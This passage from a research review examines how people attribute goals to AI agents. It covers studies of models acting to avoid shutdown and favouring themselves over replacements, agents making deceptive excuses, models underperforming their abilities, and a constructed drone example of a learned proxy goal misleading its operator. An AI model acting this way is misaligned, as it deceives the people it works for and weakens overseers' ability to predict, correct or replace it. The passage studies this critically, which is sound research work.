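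Other evidence of self-preservation is open to similar doubts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 16 models faced a fictional crisis in which they might be shut down. Some acted to preserve themselves, but the scenario made a harmful act the only way to protect their goal, and some reasoned about the company's interests instead of their own. The review concludes that such evidence can't yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to an end from simpler patterns of behavior that the scenario triggers.

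*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for self-preservation that doesn't rely on what models report about themselves, since a model may have learned to deny that motive. Each model recommends whether to keep an AI system or replace it, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. Most of the models trained to follow instructions reversed their advice in their own favour in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios, especially when the two systems performed almost equally well.

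Changing only the model's role is a good way to isolate the effect of having something at stake. But the result could also mean that the model is behaving like the actor Summerfield and colleagues describe, who argues for whichever character he is playing. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could cast the model as a consultant hired by one side, with no stake of its own, and see whether it still favours that side.

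### Which claims need which evidence

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, use the shutdown dispute as an example of a wider fault. In their view, researchers often observe behaviour, describe it with a word such as "deception" or "self-preservation", and then treat the word as if it had established a motive. They distinguish three kinds of evidence:

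- Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate in a certain setting.
- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has some effect that matters for safety, such as misleading people, across reasonable variations.
- Causal evidence shows why it happens, by changing the supposed cause and ruling out other explanations.

A claim about a model's intentions or goals needs causal evidence. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of refusal as an example of such evidence. Researchers found a pattern in several models' internal activity that seemed to control whether the models refused harmful requests. When the researchers removed this pattern, the refusals disappeared, but the models' general abilities hardly changed.

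Looking inside a model doesn't help if researchers stop at correlations. Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on honest text that resembled deception, such as sarcasm, deliberately wrong answers in a game, and translations of someone else's lie. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive. They had apparently learned what deceptive text tends to look like, as a probe of the maze-runner's network might learn only the wall colour.

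Critics might say that waiting for causal evidence is dangerous when the harm could be catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues answer that behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring and further investigation, and that people can act on uncertain evidence without describing it as settled.

Taraz and colleagues, whose agents made excuses on Alice's behalf, respond directly to Gupta and Summerfield. They keep words like "deceive" and "goal" because they help with prediction. They argue that an observer who takes the intentional stance towards an agent and infers its goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than without that hypothesis. They define deception by the agent's behavior and make no claims about its mental states.

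This is a reasonable defence, and it concedes most of what the critics ask for. However, Taraz and colleagues offer the forecasting claim only as a remark and give no figures for it. Forecasting the rest of a run is also an easy test of a goal explanation, because the prompt, the private messages and the other agents all stay the same. An observer who simply expected more of the same excuses might do about as well.

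Another experiment in the same simulated company is better evidence. Alice's agent could use a colleague's meeting request as an excuse for missing a meeting with Bob. When the researchers removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob, agents treated the request as optional and didn't cite it. The excuse therefore depended on the goal, as the goal explanation predicts. But the goal came from Alice's messages, so the result gives no reason to expect the same model to avoid Bob on behalf of someone who doesn't want to avoid him.

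### Whether a model tries, and how it fails

Attributing a goal to an agent also creates an expectation about effort. An operator who has told an agent to do something, and sees it doing so, will expect it to use the abilities it has. Most measures of goal-directedness ask how well a goal fits the behaviour, so a weak agent that tries hard can score lower than a strong one that doesn't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent's performance with what its own capabilities would allow:

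goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its capabilities − random score)

A result of 1 means that the agent did as well as it could, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement is off by around 10%, so a good estimate takes several. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully when building them.

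For example, two blocks chosen at random from five make a tower 15 cm high on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to reach 17.2 cm, but its towers average 16.6 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.6 − 15) / (17.2 − 15), or 0.73.

In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all since replaced by newer ones. Most scored below 1 on goal-directedness, even in tasks with no more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them. Its trace showed that it understood what the goal required, but a reader relying on the trace would have predicted its next move wrongly.

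Models that scored higher on one task tended to score higher on the others, which suggests that the measure captures something general about a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still performed below its ability. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly or keep its answers short might measure each block only once because it is also pursuing those goals. Everitt and colleagues recognise this and compare it to the way people weigh a task against saving energy.

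An agent that falls short of its operator's goal may be pursuing a different one consistently, or may be failing in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which is more common by running the same model on the same task at least 30 times. They split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from run to run. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time.

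In programming tasks graded by automatic tests, an agent's code passes a given test with some probability p. The error is then 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p, the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that the last attempt failed. An agent that passes half the time scores 0.5, and one that never passes scores 0.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and questions about AI risk. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Among attempts at the same problem, the longer ones were more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones, so the pattern isn't only due to hard problems taking longer. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent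 on the hardest, a trend the researchers describe as noisy.

They conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measurements support this for the kinds of task they studied, but bias and variance don't show exactly whether an agent has a wrong goal. An agent that can't write a certain kind of program will fail the same test every time, which counts as bias even if it has no wrong goal. An agent that does have a wrong goal may achieve it on only some attempts, which adds variance.

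The choice of tasks also favours the conclusion. Exam questions and automatic tests have definite right answers, and Hägele and colleagues say that the training objective in their tasks didn't differ meaningfully from the intended one. Where the two do differ, as they did for the boat that circled to collect points, a more capable model would make the same mistake more reliably. Hägele and colleagues worry that such consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve.

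## What a mistaken goal costs an operator, and what corrects it

An agent that makes the same mistake every time is easy to supervise once the operator knows what the mistake is. Until then, it can be harder to supervise than an erratic agent, because its good record leads the operator to expect it to keep performing well. An operator who attributes the wrong goal to an agent expects the wrong behavior, watches the wrong situations, intervenes at the wrong moments, and trusts the agent where its record doesn't predict what it will do.

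### A drone and a marker

In a constructed example, a company trains a drone by rewarding it for landing on a white pad. In every training flight, an orange marker stands one metre to the left of the pad. The drone learns to fly to a spot one metre to the right of whatever is most orange. Its operator watches 200 good landings and concludes that the drone is looking for the pad.

| At the landing site | What the operator expects | What the drone does |
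|---|---|---|
| The pad and marker are in their usual places | It lands on the pad | It lands on the pad |
| Leaves cover the pad | It may not find the pad | It lands on the pad |
| Someone has moved the marker to the edge of the roof | It lands on the pad | It heads for the edge of the roof |
| The marker is away for repair, and a worker in an orange vest is nearby | It lands on the pad | It heads for the worker |

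The operator is wrong in the last three rows. When there are leaves on the pad, they take over a landing that would have gone well. Before each flight they check that the pad is clean and clear, because a dirty or blocked pad would affect a drone that was looking for it, and they have no reason to check the marker. In the last two rows they see the drone drift off course and have to decide whether it is correcting for wind.

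How long that decision takes depends on whether the operator has ever considered that the drone might be following the marker. Suppose the drone descends from 10 metres at 1.5 metres per second, so it lands in just under seven seconds, and drifts towards the moved marker all the way down. Gusts would make a drone heading for the pad drift like this in 30% of seconds, while a drone heading for the marker would do so in 90%. If the seconds count as separate evidence, each second of drift triples the odds that the drone is following the marker. The operator takes over once that explanation seems more likely than not.

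An operator who starts with a 5% belief that the drone is following the marker reaches 14% after one second, 32% after two and 59% after three, and takes over with the drone 5.5 metres up. An operator who starts at 0.1% reaches only 42% after six seconds, and the drone is on the ground before the seventh. The 200 good landings don't change either starting figure, because both explanations predict all of them.

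### Acting on an attributed goal

People seem to act on the goals they attribute to machines. Sarter and Woods studied airline crews and described pilots who experienced cockpit automation as an agent acting on its own. Unlike an airline pilot, the drone's operator has no mode display or manual to consult, and can respond to a surprise only by guessing again at the drone's goal.

Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a robot arm putting objects into a box. Someone confident that the arm will keep to this task walks close by, while someone who thinks it may turn to a new one leaves more room. To test the idea, the researchers had 102 people steer a figure across a grid, past a virtual robot. They told participants whether the robot would stay still, move at random, head for a fixed place or chase them, and made sure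 they understood.

Participants' moves gave a noisy indication of which kind of robot they had in mind. The robot behaved differently in each case, so participants may partly have been reacting to what it did. Their beliefs were also correct, so the study doesn't measure the harm a wrong belief does.

In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf describe a study in which 155 people watched a video of a person distracting a humanoid robot and moving a ball from under one cup to another. Of these viewers, 19% explained what the robot did next by its belief that the person was trying to deceive it. Thellman and de Graaf think that robots mostly have no such beliefs about other minds, so these viewers probably credited the robot with too much. They were also less willing than the others to accept unfair offers from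 the robot in a bargaining task. But viewers weren't assigned their explanations, so this group may simply have been more suspicious people.

### How far trust spreads

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on trust after a distribution shift. The researchers trained an agent to reach a goal in a simulated building with four connected rooms. During training the agent always started in the same room, and it usually failed when it started elsewhere. Online workers watched ten recordings of the agent and then answered ten questions about it in the new conditions.

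In one task, participants chose which of three videos showed what the agent did next. One was real, one came from a program that always succeeded, and one came from a program that failed in a visibly different way. In the other task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed.

| Recordings that participants watched | Chose the real video | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
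| Random runs from the usual room | 4% | 63% |
| Runs with the moments when the agent was surest what to do | 15% | 64% |
| Runs that began in places the agent didn't normally reach | 36% | 69% |

Guessing would have given 33% in the first task, so people who had watched random runs from the usual room did far worse than people who had seen nothing. They must have had a specific but wrong expectation. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants seemed to assume that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Someone who assumed this would pick the video of the agent that always succeeded.

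The unfamiliar starting points corrected this expectation but did not replace it with a better one, since 36% is hardly above chance. In the second task, the three groups did not differ reliably. Each agent in that task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the rooms came up equally often, someone who always answered "it will fail" would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

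The first task had only ten people in each group, and the agent was simple. Still, this tests the inference from "it pursues G here" to "it will pursue G there", and people got it wrong.

### Choosing examples that reveal the objective

One remedy is to choose which of the agent's behaviours the operator sees. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, used a simulated self-driving car whose objective was a weighted sum of five features, including distance to other cars, sharp acceleration and progress towards its goal. On an empty road, the car drives the same way whatever the weights are. When it has to merge next to another car, it either speeds up and merges ahead or brakes and merges behind, and the choice shows how it weighs safety against speed.

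Their program treats the viewer as an inverse planner who infers the weights from the car's paths, and it picks the situations that would make the viewer most confident in the true weights. For a perfect reasoner, one well-chosen example was enough, because every other set of weights would have produced a path at least slightly different from the one shown. Real viewers can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also tried models in which the viewer rules out a set of weights only if its path would have looked clearly different.

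Of the 191 online participants who saw the chosen examples, 161 passed an attention check and were kept in the study. For six new traffic situations, they picked the car's path from four options and said how confident they were. Examples chosen using the best model of an imperfect viewer gave better results than those chosen using the perfect-reasoner model, but were not reliably better than eight randomly chosen examples. The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (0.03).

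The kind of example mattered much more. People who had seen the car merge only in front of other cars did worse on cases where it merged behind than people who had seen no merging at all. The first group had concluded that it always cut in. When Huang and colleagues made sure the examples covered every strategy the car used, their method did beat random examples, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, before correcting for multiple comparisons).

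*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) refines earlier models of the viewer with a method that chooses each demonstration to contradict what the viewer probably expects after the earlier ones. For example, a delivery robot first takes a two-step detour around some mud, so the viewer learns that crossing mud is at least as bad as two extra steps. The viewer may now expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour. The next demonstration therefore shows it driving straight through mud where the detour would take four steps. This method made people better at predicting the robot's behavior in difficult cases but worse in easy ones.

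In Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, the program also tests people as they learn and picks further demonstrations to address their mistakes. This cut the regret in their test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is the reward the robot would lose by following the path a person predicted instead of its own best one.

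These gains are real, and people were tested on situations they had not seen. But the robots' designers gave them their objectives, and Huang and colleagues assume that the viewer already knows which features matter. To teach someone about the drone this way, an engineer would have to list what it might care about. If the list contained distance to the pad, battery use and smoothness, the example flights would show how the drone trades speed against accuracy, but the marker would be in its usual place in all of them. The operator would get a more detailed account of a goal that the drone doesn't have.

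### Showing the moments that matter

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, start from the observation that most moments don't matter. A car on an empty road can drift a little either way, but when the car in front brakes hard there is only one good response. They call a situation critical if

best Q − average Q > t

where Q is the policy's own estimate of the reward that will follow from each action, and t is a threshold. If four actions have estimates of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the difference is 6. If they have 10, 9, 9 and 8, it is 1, and the choice hardly matters.

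The main study used two driving policies that crashed about equally often, once in 700 time steps and once in 640. The second, which had trained for less time, failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical situations for each policy, a minute of ordinary driving, or randomly chosen situations. They then said how likely they would be to take control in several new situations. Only the people who had seen critical situations were more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one.

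This result is the most relevant to an operator because it measures when people would step in, but two other findings make it less reassuring. People who had seen critical situations were less inclined to take over from either policy, including the worse one. In an earlier study with 72 people and the game Pong, participants clearly lost trust when a policy took a wrong action in a critical situation, but not when its list of critical situations left out an important one. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple.

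A mistaken goal usually shows up as that second kind of gap. The drone's list of critical situations would cover the last few metres of descent, with the pad and marker side by side, and the drone would do the right thing in each. The list would leave out a landing with the marker somewhere else, and an operator would have to think of that case unprompted. The method in Frost and colleagues' second row is a version of this remedy, and people who were given it performed well below chance after the shift.

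Huang and colleagues consider a policy that performs well in training but has odd critical situations, such as one that makes a drone very particular about its actions whenever something orange appears. They suspect that such a policy will fail somewhere outside its training. If they are right, an operator could use the method to detect that the goal explanation is wrong, even if the method doesn't supply the right one. Nobody in their studies had to make that judgment about a policy that had learned a proxy.

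### Motion that shows where the robot is going

A robot can also move in a way that makes its goal obvious. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa introduced the idea in 2013, and *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) gives their definition of a legible path as one that lets an observer confidently infer the correct goal. A robot arm reaching for the left of two cups might swing wide to the left early on, because the shorter, direct path would leave an observer unsure for longer.

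The optimised films of the helpful robot and the cheese used the same principle, so there is little doubt that movement can make a goal easier to read. For a trained policy, the difficulty is identifying the correct goal, because somebody has to tell the program which goal to make legible. If the drone's engineers add a sweeping approach that points clearly at the pad, the operator will be surer that the drone is going to the pad, but the last metres will still depend on the marker.

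Legible motion works well when an engineer has written the planner and wants bystanders to know which of several known goals it has. It doesn't help anyone find out the goal of a learned policy, and it can hide a mistaken goal.

### Pulling the goal and the proxy apart

The drone's operator needs to see a flight with the marker moved away from the pad. Frost and colleagues' method partly meets this need. A second program steers the agent to places it doesn't normally visit, then hands back control so the viewer can see how the agent copes. But this changes only the starting point. At a training site where the marker always stands next to the pad, the drone could start from anywhere and still land correctly, unless the marker was out of the camera's view. Frost and colleagues say their method is unlikely to help with situations the agent can't reach in its training environment.

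Another method edits the game image that an agent sees. Researchers choose a different action, and a neural network makes the smallest change to the image that would lead the agent to choose that action. Objects that the agent ignores tend to stay the same. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) tested this by asking people who were not machine learning experts which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The flawed agent could not see the gun at the bottom of the screen. According to Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, the edited images helped people identify the flawed agent.

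Huber and colleagues made the task harder. They trained three agents to play Pacman. One was rewarded in the usual way and gained most from eating blue ghosts, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one was rewarded for staying alive. Participants had to say which objects mattered most to each agent. People who saw only ordinary game images scored an average of 0.8 out of three, those who also saw images edited by the older method scored 1.18, and those who saw images edited by a new method scored 1.65.

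The participants then chose which agent should play for them if they wanted to score points, or to survive as long as possible. The edited images made no difference to these choices. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing well also requires knowing the game. People often assume that an agent which survives longer will score more, but an aggressive one can earn far more by hunting blue ghosts. Someone can therefore know an agent's goal and still mispredict the outcome.

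The smallest change to the picture that made the drone veer left would be to shift the marker left and leave the pad alone, and an operator who saw that would have good reason to doubt the pad explanation. The method is promising for this reason, but it is still unreliable. Huber and colleagues' edited images produced the intended action in only 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for the older method. An operator might therefore see a moved marker that had no effect on the drone.

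Physically moving the marker avoids this problem, because one test flight then shows how the drone actually responds. Like every other remedy here, though, it requires someone to suspect the marker first. Wrong examples may help with that. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) had people correct wrong demonstrations of a robot's behaviour and explain their reasoning aloud, and the combination seemed to help them remember the policy for longer. Asking an operator why a landing beside the marker is wrong would at least make them think about the marker.

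### Why stating the reward can make things worse

Telling an operator what the engineers rewarded doesn't show which goal the drone learned. "We rewarded it for landing on the pad" is true whether the drone learned to look for the pad or to follow the marker, because both kinds of drone collected the full reward on every training flight. An operator who thought there was a 5% chance that the drone follows the marker should still think so after hearing this.

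An operator who thinks it describes the drone's aim will probably drop the suspicion instead. In the earlier calculation, lowering that suspicion from 5% to 0.1% changed the operator's decision from taking over at 5.5 metres to not taking over at all. The 200 landings then seem to confirm what the engineers said.

No study has measured this effect directly, but some show how strongly information about reward shapes people's accounts. Most of Anderson and colleagues' participants who wrote that the game-playing agent was maximizing its score had seen bars showing its expected points. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether such information helps people name an agent's goal. They trained agents on Ms. Pacman with four rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for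 losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and chose the agent's goal from the list of four, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

| Explanation of the agent's decision | Correct | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Text and chart of the reward it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% |
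| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| Image with the most influential parts highlighted | 22.5% | 24.4% |

The reward charts helped with only one goal, losing a life. People recognised it about half the time, because that agent was the only one that predicted negative rewards, and were close to guessing on the other three goals. When people saw only a description of the next action, they chose "survive" or "eat dots" in 255 of 400 answers. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is doing something sensible, which would also favour the pad over the marker.

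Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. "Very confident" answers were clearly more accurate than chance only for the video, though the exact figures are uncertain because each explanation received between 31 and 58 such answers. People's ratings of how well they had understood an explanation were also not a useful guide to whether they had named the right goal.

Towers and colleagues count the training reward as the agent's true goal, so if one of their agents had learned a proxy, a participant who spotted it would have scored zero. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with the smaller goals an agent pursues along the way, and reports no known objective way to establish the right answer for them.

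### The case for keeping goal talk

Operators still have good reason to explain machines by their goals. The drone reaches the ground in seven seconds, which is too little time to examine a network's weights. "It's going for the pad" is quick to think and easy to pass on to a colleague at the end of a shift.

Predicting a machine's behaviour from its goal works when the machine really has that goal. Narayan's participants learned the policies of two simple robots, with the objects disguised as coloured shapes so that nobody could rely on knowing what a taxi or a skateboard is for. Those who reasoned about what the robot was rewarded for, and predicted its moves from that, did best. Lage and colleagues found the same pattern with a grid of coloured squares. Narayan also reports that earlier researchers found that raw reward numbers overwhelmed people when the task was complex, so replacing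 goals with more exact information could easily make operators worse at their jobs.

Thellman and de Graaf go further and argue that robots should explain themselves in terms of wants and beliefs, since people already interpret behaviour that way and prefer such explanations. The preference is a weak argument on its own, because the explanations people like may not be the ones that help them predict behaviour. Huber and colleagues' participants understood the agents best with the new edited images, yet were no more satisfied than people who got no explanation, and people who saw the older kind of edited image were less satisfied.

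An explanation that is often right can still be dangerous to rely on. If the marker is in its usual place at 99% of landings, an operator who believes the drone is aiming for the pad will be right about where it heads 99% of the time. At 20 landings a day, the drone will still head for the wrong spot about once every five days. Most of these failures will follow a long run of successes, so the operator will be slow to step in.

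Goal explanations are quick to use, so the operator could keep the goal and add the conditions under which it has held: "it goes for the pad when the orange marker is beside it". An engineer can write this without knowing whether the drone is following the pad or the marker, because it describes the training flights. Nobody has yet tested whether such wording makes people step in sooner, but it gives the operator a reason to look for the marker before the drone starts to descend.
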